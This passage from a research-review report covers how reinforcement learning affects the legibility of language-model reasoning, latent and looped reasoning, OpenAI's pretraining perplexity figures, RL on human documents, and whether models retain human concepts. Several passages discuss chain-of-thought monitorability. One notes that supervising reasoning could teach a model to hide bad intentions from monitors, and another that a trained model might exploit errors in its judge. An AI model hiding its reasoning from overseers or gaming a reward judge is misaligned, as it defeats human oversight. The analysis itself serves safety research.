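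Newer evidence from closed models is limited because developers usually show users only summaries of the reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues (2026) extracted hidden reasoning from deployed models, and Jiao and colleagues report that it contained obscure passages on challenging tasks. This suggests that the problem didn't end with o3 and GPT-5, but the evidence includes no rate, so it doesn't show whether the problem is getting worse.

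### Measurements on open models

Sullivan and Koller compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained each of three small base models five times with each method. To measure legibility, they cut each chain of thought at ten points and had three other small models guess the answer from the partial reasoning, without the question. They counted a guess as correct if it matched the trained model's own answer.

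| Model | Accuracy before training | After RL | After fine-tuning | Legibility after RL, relative to fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The first column counts a problem as solved if either the model's first or last answer was right, because the untrained models often continued by inventing new questions. The last column is the area between two curves that show how often the readers guessed correctly.

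Reinforcement learning (RL) made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning harder to follow than fine-tuning did, but not Qwen's. Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference to how new the task was to each model. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two thirds of its gain came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems, and their language changed as they did. Models from separate RL runs of Llama or Gemma were also worse at following one another's reasoning than models from separate fine-tuning runs, which suggests that each RL run changed the language in a different way.

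The pattern fits the researchers' hypothesis, but the evidence comes from three small models and one dataset. The fine-tuned models had learned from worked solutions in a fairly uniform style, which may have made their answers easier to guess. Comparing checkpoints with similar accuracy gave nearly the same results, so the difference isn't just due to one method producing more accurate models.

Roytburg and colleagues used a similar method on a much larger scale. They gave two weak models problems from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admission tests, along with parts of 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open reasoning models, and measured how often the weak models reached the correct answer. More accurate models tended to write slightly less helpful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate at 81 percent but ranked 11th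 in helpfulness. Strong models' reasoning can still help weaker ones, since Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, at 70 percent accuracy, ranked first and DeepSeek-R1, which was about as accurate, ranked third.

This study measured how useful the reasoning was, not how strangely it was worded. A short solution in perfect English can still skip steps a weak model needs, and GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning was fairly concise. The study also compared finished models that differed in many ways, so it can't isolate the effect of RL.

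*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) gives a more direct comparison, based on another model's readability ratings. Training only for correct answers lowered the average rating by 2.1 points, to the lowest of the methods compared, while training the model to actually use its written reasoning raised it by 1.5 points. The method that combined the two goals scored 94.1, so the differences are small and the texts are mostly readable.

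Readable reasoning may still leave out what determined the answer. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju tested this in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) by adding hints to questions and checking whether a second model, the monitor, could tell from the reasoning that a hint had influenced the answer. Their score multiplies the share of influenced answers the monitor catches by the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly labels as such. A monitor that gets 80 percent of each group right scores 0.64.

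Xiong and colleagues trained two models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, for 800 RL steps. The effect of RL depended heavily on the training tasks. When all the tasks were mathematics, the average score rose by as much as 0.11 in the first 300 steps, then fell 0.04 from that peak. With a mixture of mathematics, code, science and instruction following, it rose by 0.15 and then by another 0.09. They attribute the gains mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the question. They found little sign that the answers depended more on the written reasoning, so a better score doesn't mean that the text contained more of the computation.

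### Shorthand, leftovers or a product of the training setup

Some unusual language is useful. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, plays games whose rules it has to discover. Astra writes the notes it carries forward in its own compact algebraic notation for objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. A person would need time to learn the notation, but it records the same sort of information a human player might write down.

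Other work shows that models can invent and use such codes. Sullivan and Koller describe a 2018 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel in which simple networks developed a code with reusable parts when they were trained by RL to achieve goals together. Zhu and colleagues (2026) prompted language models to compress text into a form that the models could still read but people couldn't. Neither experiment tested whether models develop such codes when RL rewards only an answer. In the first, the reward depended on communication, and in the second, the researchers asked for compression.

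Some of the private-sounding language models use is evidently a habit that doesn't save words. *The unintelligibility is ours* argues that repeating a word, as in o3's "disclaim disclaim", is neither shorter nor more expressive than English, and that o3's style drifted because nothing encouraged it to write like a person. Sullivan and Koller give a milder example from the prose of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means "only owners can merge", which is four words instead of seven.

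The training setup could also explain why some models write more strangely than others. *Long post trying to address comments from a few different threads*, a forum comment, suggests that Anthropic's models reason in readable English partly because each new model first learns from an earlier one's reasoning. This would pass on the effects of any earlier training toward readable text. The comment presents this as a guess, and outsiders can't check it without knowing how Anthropic trains its models.

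A model could inherit strange language in the same way. "Illusions" occurs in both the o3 and GPT-5 passages, and readers have also found "marinade" and "overshadow" in both models' reasoning. If separate training runs drift in different directions, as Sullivan and Koller found in their small models, two models would be unlikely to acquire the same odd words independently. GPT-5 may have learned from o3's reasoning, or the two may have had similar training, but a few shared words aren't enough evidence to tell which.

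These explanations can all be true of the same model. A word might spread by chance, become useful because later reasoning comes to depend on it, and then pass to the next model through training data. Jose's removal experiment might show that the word is useful, but it couldn't show how the word first appeared.

Training models to produce readable reasoning may also make that reasoning less revealing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company tries not to supervise the chain of thought, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. OpenAI designed its first reasoning product to hide the chain of thought from users, mainly to protect it from such pressure. A reward for readable text, like DeepSeek's, is a form of supervision. Rewarding the proportion of English words probably carries little risk, but a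 broader reward for reasoning that reads well might teach a model to please readers rather than reveal how it reasons.

### Reasoning without words

A model also computes inside its layers before it writes each token, and that computation never appears as text. In his essay of September 6, 2026, Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models are becoming "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". He links this to better pretraining, so RL isn't the only reason written reasoning may reveal less. He also writes that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and that reasoning increasingly blends with messages and tool use that OpenAI does have to supervise. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

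Some researchers have deliberately replaced written reasoning steps with internal ones. In 2024, Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". A language model normally turns the vector from its last layer into a token and uses that token as its next input. Coconut feeds the vector back in instead, so the input doesn't have to correspond to any word. A token can carry at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers has room for 65,536 bits, although a model would use only a fraction of them.

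*Learning to Refine Hidden States for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (2026) says such methods are attractive because they avoid the processing needed to write long explanations, which may not reflect the model's actual computation. It proposes repeatedly refining the model's internal state before it produces any text.

Looped transformers, a more limited alternative, pass each token through the same block of layers several times before producing the next one. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes an AI-compiled summary of the research. Among the models of substantial size in the summary, the 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn used the most loops, an average of 32. Ouro (2025) used four, and Loopie (2026), the largest looped model in the summary at 20 billion parameters, used two. More looping evidently hasn't always been the better use of computation.

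Of the leading laboratories, OpenAI came closest to acknowledging such a design. In September 2026, the news site The Information reported that Astra uses a looped transformer. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …* that OpenAI researchers objected to the coverage and said the company had limited its use of the design to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". No leading developer appears to have said publicly that it uses Coconut's method, in which whole steps of reasoning pass from one position to the next without being converted into words.

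The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that reusing layers, as looped transformers do, adds computation before each token but doesn't stop a model from writing out its reasoning. Kahn therefore seems mistaken in describing looped transformers as producing no natural-language text except the final answer. A looped model may need fewer written steps, but the same is true of a larger ordinary model.

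The forum post cites an estimate that GPT-3 performs about 400 sequential operations per token. If Astra performed 800, a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens would still involve 800,000 sequential operations, with a written token after every 800. Safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that OpenAI could later increase the number of loops. Depth is easier to increase in a looped model than in an ordinary one because it doesn't require more layers, although some looped models become unreliable when they run more loops than they did in training.

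### Words and concepts

Strange wording can express familiar concepts. A model that switches from the English word for sepsis to the Chinese one still sorts patients the same way, and Astra's notation describes objects and rules that people recognize. Even "disclaim disclaim" may be a verbal habit that accompanies an ordinary calculation. To show that a model had developed an unfamiliar concept, researchers would need to look at its internal activations, as they did with AlphaZero, or show that the odd words consistently track something people have no name for.

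Even when a model reasons in ordinary words, it may not use them with their ordinary meanings. In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, an RL-trained model reasons about a dog-grooming bill in recognizable English but treats the cost of the grooming as the cost of the dog. That is probably just confusion in a small model. But a more capable model could use a familiar word such as "sepsis" for a slightly different group of patients, and a reader of its reasoning might notice only when the model and a physician disagreed about a case.

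## Pretraining improves again, and reinforcement learning is applied to human text, 2025 to 2026

Pachocki said OpenAI's models were getting better at working without written reasoning partly because pretraining had improved, and in November 2026 he published figures for the pretraining gains. Those figures are evidence against a one-way move from pretraining to RL, as is research from 2025 that applied RL to ordinary documents by rewarding a model for working out what the writer wrote next.

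### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI, charts the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is the pretraining loss L, measured on text the model has not trained on. In this chart, that text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

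Pachocki calls a language model a compressor, because good predictions allow short encodings. An ideal encoding stores a token to which the model assigns probability p in −log₂ p bits. At a log-perplexity of 0.91, a million tokens of code would take about 164 kilobytes, and at 0.76 about 137 kilobytes.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
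| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The chart shows more models than the essay's text discusses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. The loss began to fall with GPT-5.3 in early 2026. GPT-6.2 has a far lower loss than GPT-5.2, and an unreleased internal model has a lower one still.

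GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, is an exception to the flat stretch. It scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did roughly a year later, so OpenAI could already train a better base model in early 2025 than the one it used for GPT-5. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute is consistent with this. So is Kourabi and Patel's claim that OpenAI kept building on GPT-4o, which would explain the flat stretch because models with the same base have the same pretraining loss. The flat stretch probably reflects OpenAI's choice of which models to develop more than any limit on pretraining.

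Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. He writes that automation played a smaller part, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart plotted against training FLOP, which would help separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

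### Does pretraining create the abilities?

Pachocki writes that pretraining creates a model's abilities, and that later methods such as prompting, fine-tuning and RL elicit them. He says GPT-4 could already make productive use of a chain of thought, which led OpenAI to train reasoning models. After giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, the company switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, which "started producing groundbreaking results". Raschka similarly says that pretraining supplies the knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it.

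The chess experiments support part of this account, because models that predicted human games better also solved more puzzles after RL. OpenAI's mathematics results are weaker evidence, because the new model may also have had more RL, better tools or more time to reason. Mowshowitz asks how much of the correlation arises because everything improves over time. A fairer test would apply the same RL to base models with different log-perplexities, as Shen and colleagues did in chess.

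OpenAI's chart shows that pretraining loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet the company's models became far better at mathematics and programming. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. These rates cover the whole industry, not just OpenAI, but they suggest that reasoning accounts for much of the recent progress. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

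Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its log-perplexity. He could reply that GPT-4 already had those abilities in latent form. But if it took years of RL research to bring them out, the word "elicit" makes that work sound easier than it was. Whether RL only sharpens existing abilities is also still disputed.

Log-perplexity also doesn't predict which abilities will appear. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would emerge at these values, and he doesn't know what to expect at 0.68 to 0.70. He still proposes that developers agree not to pass certain limits, based partly on log-perplexity, until they can monitor their models better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports Google DeepMind researchers' objection that a low score doesn't prove a model is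 accurate.

### Problems with the measurement

A test on one company's code may not represent prediction in general. Adding more code to the pretraining mix could lower the loss on this test while doing little to improve prediction of text about history or medicine. Pachocki chose the test because OpenAI relies on it most, and he concedes that it would be a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. The same problem could affect newer models if the share of code in their training data changed.

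The test may not be entirely human writing either. If OpenAI's programmers were already using language models when the company took the snapshot, those models wrote some of the code, which might be especially easy for later models to predict.

The amount of test text is small, which OpenAI admits, according to Mowshowitz. This affects comparisons between models less than it affects any single loss value, because an unusually difficult file raises every model's loss. But a few habits of OpenAI's programmers could strongly influence the results.

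Changes in tokenizers are a separate problem. A tokenizer is the program that divides text into tokens, and a model with longer tokens has more to predict in each one. If a new tokenizer divided the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, log-perplexity would rise from 0.91 to 0.96 even if the model predicted the code exactly as well as before, because the same total surprise would be spread over fewer tokens. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy describe such differences as systematic and propose a way to adjust for them.

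GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k. According to *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, written before the 2026 models, every OpenAI model since GPT-4o had used o200k, which has about twice as many tokens. If OpenAI didn't correct for the switch, the chart may understate the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The switch couldn't explain the fall in 2026 if OpenAI kept o200k.

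Measuring surprise per byte avoids the problem, because the number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

bits per byte = (L / ln 2) × (number of tokens / number of bytes)

The size of the improvement is also hard to interpret because nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this code, which is E in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. If E were 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed nearly half of the avoidable loss, but if E were 0.3, it would have removed only a quarter. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents for ordinary text, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, imply that the avoidable loss falls roughly as compute to the power of −0.15 when compute is split optimally between the two. Without better methods, the improvement would then take about 70 times as much compute if E were 0.6 and about 6 times as much if it were 0.3. The exponents for OpenAI's code could well be different,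 but equal steps on the chart still needn't represent equal progress.

Toby Ord, who analyzed the slopes of OpenAI's earlier charts, worries that the shape of this chart is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. None of the known problems clearly explains the fall in 2026, though a change in the share of code could have contributed.

### Microsoft's result

With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran MAI-2 Base on the same test as a partial outside check and got 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, said in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes that this was "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' numbers are directly comparable because the models use the same tokenizer, but most other numbers are not. For example, the K2 flagship's training loss of 0.98 is close to GPT-3.5's 0.99, but the two losses come from different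 text, so we can't tell from them which model predicts better. Suleyman suggests using bits per byte for wider comparisons.

MAI-2 Base is apparently the model that Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) calls MAI-Base-2. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active, and Microsoft pretrained it on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for 38 days in August and September 2026. At a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip and the 15 to 35 percent utilization that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining, the run would have taken 2 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at most a sixth of the outside estimate for Grok 4's pretraining.

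If the estimates are about right, a laboratory can therefore reach this level of prediction without an exceptionally large training run. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reports Microsoft's claim that MAI-2 Base's pretraining was 4 to 12 times as FLOP-efficient as DeepSeek V4 Pro Base's. Microsoft made the comparison itself, and the wide range suggests that the advantage depends heavily on what is measured.

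### Better prediction and the source of the text

These results show that developers were still improving pretraining in 2026, but not that the models learned from more human writing. Kang and colleagues' mixtures showed that rephrased text can also lower a model's loss on human text, so two models with the same log-perplexity could have very different shares of human text in their training data.

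In its report on an earlier model, MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) states the principle that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited", and criticizes distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. If Microsoft applied this principle to MAI-2 Base, the model would have learned little from other models' reasoning. We can't confirm that from a log-perplexity of 0.819, and the principle may still allow some rephrased web pages.

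The figures also don't show the balance between RL and pretraining. OpenAI could have spent more on both in 2026, and either's share could have risen. Cursor reported some of the highest post-training shares and is now training a much larger model from scratch, so heavy use of RL evidently doesn't remove the need for new pretraining.

### Rewarding a model for predicting a document

RL can use ordinary documents as training data, because a model's predictions can be checked against the words that come next in the text. Qingxiu Dong and colleagues used this idea in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, a June 2025 paper from Microsoft Research and two Chinese universities.

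The model reads a document up to some point, writes a chain of thought about what might come next, and then predicts the continuation. It does this eight times at each position. Each prediction earns a reward of 1 if it matches the start of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. The human text therefore provides both the question and the correct answer.

The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. Most tokens in a document are too predictable to be worth reasoning about, so they used a smaller model to find the uncertain ones. They then measured how often each method predicted the next token correctly:

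| Method | Easy positions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, predicting directly | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Original model, reasoning first | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| After reinforcement pre-training, reasoning first | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

The original model did very badly at this task when it reasoned first, probably because it had learned to solve problems rather than guess how a text continues. Most of the improvement over the middle row may therefore come from learning what the task required. Direct prediction is a fairer baseline, and the gain over it is 3 to 4 percentage points.

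The training also helped with later RL. After a further round of RL on questions with checkable answers, the model scored 58.3 percent, compared with 52.7 percent for the original model after the same round. A third version, which was first trained on the same mathematical text with ordinary next-token prediction, scored only 13.0 percent. The next-token training seems to have damaged the model's habit of reasoning, so this version is a weak baseline for judging what ordinary pretraining could add.

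Exact matching can penalize a prediction that makes the same point as the document in different words. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (September 2025), Siheng Li and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese company Tencent, train a model to predict a whole segment of text, such as the next sentence. A second model judges whether the prediction matches the meaning of the actual text. In one version of the task, the first model sees only the preceding text, and in another it fills a gap using the text on both sides.

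After this training, Qwen3-4B-Base, an Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters, improved by 3.0 percentage points on MMLU, 8.1 on a set of graduate-level science questions and 6.6 on the 2024 AIME. The method rewards a model for predicting the content of human text, even if its wording differs. The reward depends on another model's assessment, so the model being trained might learn to exploit errors in that assessment.

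Nvidia's method needs neither exact matching nor a judge. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues describe it in *RLP* (2025). They compare how probable the real next token is with and without a chain of thought:

r = log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, c) − log p̄(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here c is the chain of thought, xₜ is the next token in the document, and p̄ is the prediction of a slowly updated copy of the model that doesn't reason first. If the copy gives the right token a 10 percent probability and the model gives it 40 percent after reasoning, the reward is log 4, or 1.39. If the model gives it only 5 percent after reasoning, the reward is −0.69. The model can therefore learn from a thought that helped only a little, whereas a pass-or-fail score treats that thought the same as a useless one.

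This training raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on eight mathematics and science tests by 19 percent. It raised the average of a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model from 42.8 to 61.3 percent. Base models have had little practice in reasoning before they answer, so ordinary post-training might also have produced some of these gains. When the researchers gave models with and without RLP the same post-training, the RLP models stayed ahead.

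All three papers started from models that had already gone through ordinary pretraining, and the largest had 14 billion parameters. They show that RL on documents can improve a small model that already writes well, but not that it could replace ordinary pretraining or would be worth the cost for a leading model.

Predicting a token this way takes far more compute than ordinary pretraining, which uses six operations per parameter per token. If a model makes eight attempts at a position and writes 1,000 tokens in each, at about eight operations per parameter per token, predicting one human token takes about 64,000 operations per parameter. The method makes sense only for tokens that are worth reasoning about, or if the reasoning it teaches is useful elsewhere.

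### The RL share and the human-text share

In the earlier hypothetical, a developer used a third of its compute, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for RL and 40 percent to predict human text. If it ran all its RL on human documents instead, the RL share would still be one third, but the human-text share would rise to 73 percent. If it then doubled the RL compute, the RL share would rise to half and the human-text share to 80 percent.

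Those percentages count all the compute used to reach a prediction, including the chain of thought. Counting human tokens gives a very different result, because the model would write thousands of tokens for each one it predicts. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of this kind of RL would cover about 8 billion positions in human documents, while pretraining would cover about 100 trillion human tokens. RL on documents can therefore use a large share of the compute while adding almost nothing to the human text the model learns from.

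Developers can also apply the same methods to text that humans didn't write, such as rephrased pages or another model's reasoning traces. To work out the human-text share, an outsider would need to know what text the model predicted during RL, who wrote it, and how much compute the RL used.

Unlike RL on outcomes, RL on human documents rewards a model for predicting what a person wrote. In the hospital notes, a chain of thought that helps predict the physician's words is rewarded even if the physician was wrong about the patient.

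## Whether and when less human text would weaken the pull toward human concepts

RL on outcomes and repeated training on machine-written text could move a model away from the categories physicians use in hospital notes. The model could also keep those categories because it learned them before RL began, because physicians still write its tasks, or because the categories work well for anyone who treats patients. Researchers disagree about how much each of these factors matters.

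### The case for weakening

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger writes that Olah, who then led an OpenAI team studying the insides of neural networks, expected models' concepts to change as the models improved. In Olah's view, weak models lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that are hard to interpret, while stronger models have clearer concepts. He found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue up to roughly human ability, after which models would use concepts that were still clear but "quite alien". Hubinger wrote the account after long discussion with Olah, but stresses that it is his own interpretation.

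Hubinger doubts that models have to become harder to interpret past that point. He thinks the predicted decline assumes that people inspect models without help, and that a person with capable AI tools might still understand them.

Olah's argument is about a model's ability more than its training data. Human text also records things its writers didn't choose, such as laboratory results and deaths. A network that represented a disease more accurately than physicians do could predict these results and deaths better, so a capable enough model might learn unfamiliar concepts from human text alone. If Olah is right, models could move away from human concepts as they improve, even if the share of human text stays the same. A smaller share would move them further, because physicians' own judgments would matter less to the loss.

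Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make an argument that does depend on the source of the data. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton helped found modern RL. They argue that when an expert scores an action without seeing its consequences, the model can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues. They propose using "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment. For example, a health assistant's reward could depend on a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity instead of an expert's opinion of its advice.

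Silver and Sutton apply the same argument to reasoning. A system trained on human thoughts from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thoughts from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by testing ideas against the world, so Silver and Sutton conclude that AI systems must do the same to get past current ideas. They also think there are surely more efficient ways of thinking than human language. They concede that moving away from human data may make AI systems harder to interpret.

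The historical examples show that testing ideas can produce new concepts, but they don't show that people would be unable to learn those concepts. Nobody knew quantum mechanics 150 years ago, and students now learn it from textbooks. Some of AlphaZero's unusual chess plans also seem to have been teachable.

Silver and Sutton's main example from mathematics is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more through RL. They report that it proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. But mathematicians defined the terms it worked in, and people built the system that checked its proofs. So human influence on its concepts wasn't necessarily very low, even though people wrote only about 0.1 percent of the proofs.

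One part of their case looks weaker than it did in April 2025. They wrote that progress from supervised learning on human data was slowing, but OpenAI's pretraining loss fell sharply in 2026. Synthetic text may have contributed to that drop.

### Where human influence persists

DeepSeek, xAI and Cursor all applied RL to pretrained models, so the reasoning that RL first reinforced was mostly in human terms. Jiao and colleagues measured only a small change in wording after ordinary GRPO. This suggests that RL may also leave most internal representations in place, though they didn't look inside the model.

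A model that starts from human text can still move away from human concepts during RL. For example, a reward for patients' recovery does not favor keeping a physician's category that has stopped being useful. Starting from human text therefore matters most when RL is short or when the existing concepts already earn high scores.

Synthetic text also carries human concepts, since a model that learned about sepsis from physicians will use the category in the text it writes. But small copying errors could add up over many generations.

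People also still supply tasks and judgments. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that each new skill requires at least hundreds of human experts, who write example solutions and grading rubrics and explain their reasoning. Data companies advertise for lawyers to write realistic securities filings and for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. Patel says these companies earn billions of dollars a year.

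The experts' explanations probably affect a model's concepts more than the tasks do, because the explanations show the model which categories the experts used. Rubrics fall in between. A rubric that gives points for recognizing sepsis rewards the model for using that category, while a score based only on whether the patient survived does not.

Patel's essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) explains why real-world outcomes can't easily replace this work. RL needs tasks that a model can attempt many times from the same starting point. A thousand copies of a model can each work on its own copy of the same software project, but they can't all practice buying things on Amazon's real website, because Amazon would block them. Starting a business or winning an election takes months or years, and nobody can rerun either one to find out which decision mattered.

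For now, most rewards of the kind Silver and Sutton want have to come from simulators, many of which people build. Patel expects this to change for computer use once models can build accurate copies of websites themselves. He also wants models to learn from the work they do for users. That would expose them to more real outcomes, but also to much new human writing and the unwritten habits of human organizations.

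### Whether the world fixes the concepts

The share of human text in training would matter less if the world led different learners to the same concepts. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. For example, a gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but their individual positions have almost no effect on anything far away. Temperature and pressure summarize nearly everything about the gas that does have an effect. A learner with limited memory that has to predict how the gas affects its surroundings would therefore benefit from representing temperature and pressure, even if it had never been trained on human writing about physics.

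Wentworth and David Lorell later worked out conditions under which one learner's concept must contain another's. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, such as two distant regions of a gas. Suppose the first learner has a variable Λ that accounts for everything the two parts have in common, and the second has a variable Λ′ that it can work out from either part alone:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

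Λ′ = f(X₁) = g(X₂)

Once we know Λ, the two parts are independent, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent too. But they are also always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal cannot vary. Λ therefore determines Λ′. If each learner's variable meets both conditions, each learner can translate its concept into the other's, regardless of how the learners were trained.

Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions, because it can be determined from either region and accounts for most of what the regions share. Sepsis is much further from meeting them, since a blood test alone often can't show whether a patient has it, and physicians have revised its official definition more than once. The result also assumes that both learners predict the same parts of the world and agree on the probabilities, so it gives little reason to expect that a system trained on patients' recovery would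 arrive at the physicians' category.

Some categories exist only because people use them. A contract is valid if courts treat it as valid, so a model rewarded for winning cases would need to represent judges' categories even if it had read few legal documents. The share of human text in training probably matters most for useful human categories that a learner rewarded for outcomes could improve on, unlike temperature or contract validity. Many medical diagnoses may be of this kind.

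Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued more broadly in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024) that neural networks represent things more similarly as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. They proposed that this happens because the networks are approaching the same statistical model of reality. If that is right, a model trained on less human text should end up with much the same representation.

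In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the main test with a correction for chance. They gave 1,024 images to vision models and the matching texts to language models, and compared 204 pairs of models. One of their measures finds the ten items closest to each item in each model and counts how many the two lists share. Unrelated models would share about 1 percent of the items on their lists by chance, since each list contains ten of the 1,023 other items.

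Another measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities among all items at once. Even unrelated models can score well above zero on it, and the score rises as models get wider (use more numbers to represent each item). Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two models with 40 layers each have 1,600 pairs, so one pair may match well by luck. More capable models tend to be wider and deeper, so both effects could be mistaken for convergence.

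To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between images and texts many times and recorded how high the score got by chance. If s is the real score and τ is the score that only about 5 percent of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

s_cal = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

The correction turns a raw score of 0.5 with a chance threshold of 0.4 into 0.17, and a raw score of 0.3 with a threshold of 0.05 into 0.26. It can therefore change which of two pairs of models scores higher.

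The correction lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' performance from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. As language models improved, they more closely matched vision models on which items were close to each other, but not on how far apart those items were. Gröger and colleagues proposed a narrower hypothesis, named after Plato's student Aristotle, that networks converge only on these local relationships.

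Others dispute what the correction shows. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best match over many layers can itself remove a trend, so they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they cover near or distant items. The contrast between them may therefore not reflect a difference between local and global agreement.

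*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that a statistical match doesn't establish that two models represent the same thing, since larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations. The paper suggests looking at how models use their representations in tasks. The objection is weaker against the agreement about neighbors, which survived the correction for chance, but even that agreement doesn't show what either model represents.

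Models can also agree with each other without matching reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that models converge "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what they converge to. People took the photographs and wrote the texts in these experiments, so the vision and language models both learned from human choices about what to record. The language models that Gröger and colleagues tested, such as Meta's original LLaMA, were also base models trained mostly on human text, so their similarity doesn't show what a model would learn from heavy RL or from many generations of synthetic data.

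### Evidence from language models

*Absolute Zero*, a 2025 paper by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, comes close to removing people from the choice of tasks. A language model wrote small programming problems and then tried to solve them. It had to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program from examples of both. A Python interpreter ran the code and checked the answers. The model also earned a reward for writing problems it could solve only some of the time. Its scores on coding and mathematics tests improved, although the researchers gave it no outside problems during this training.

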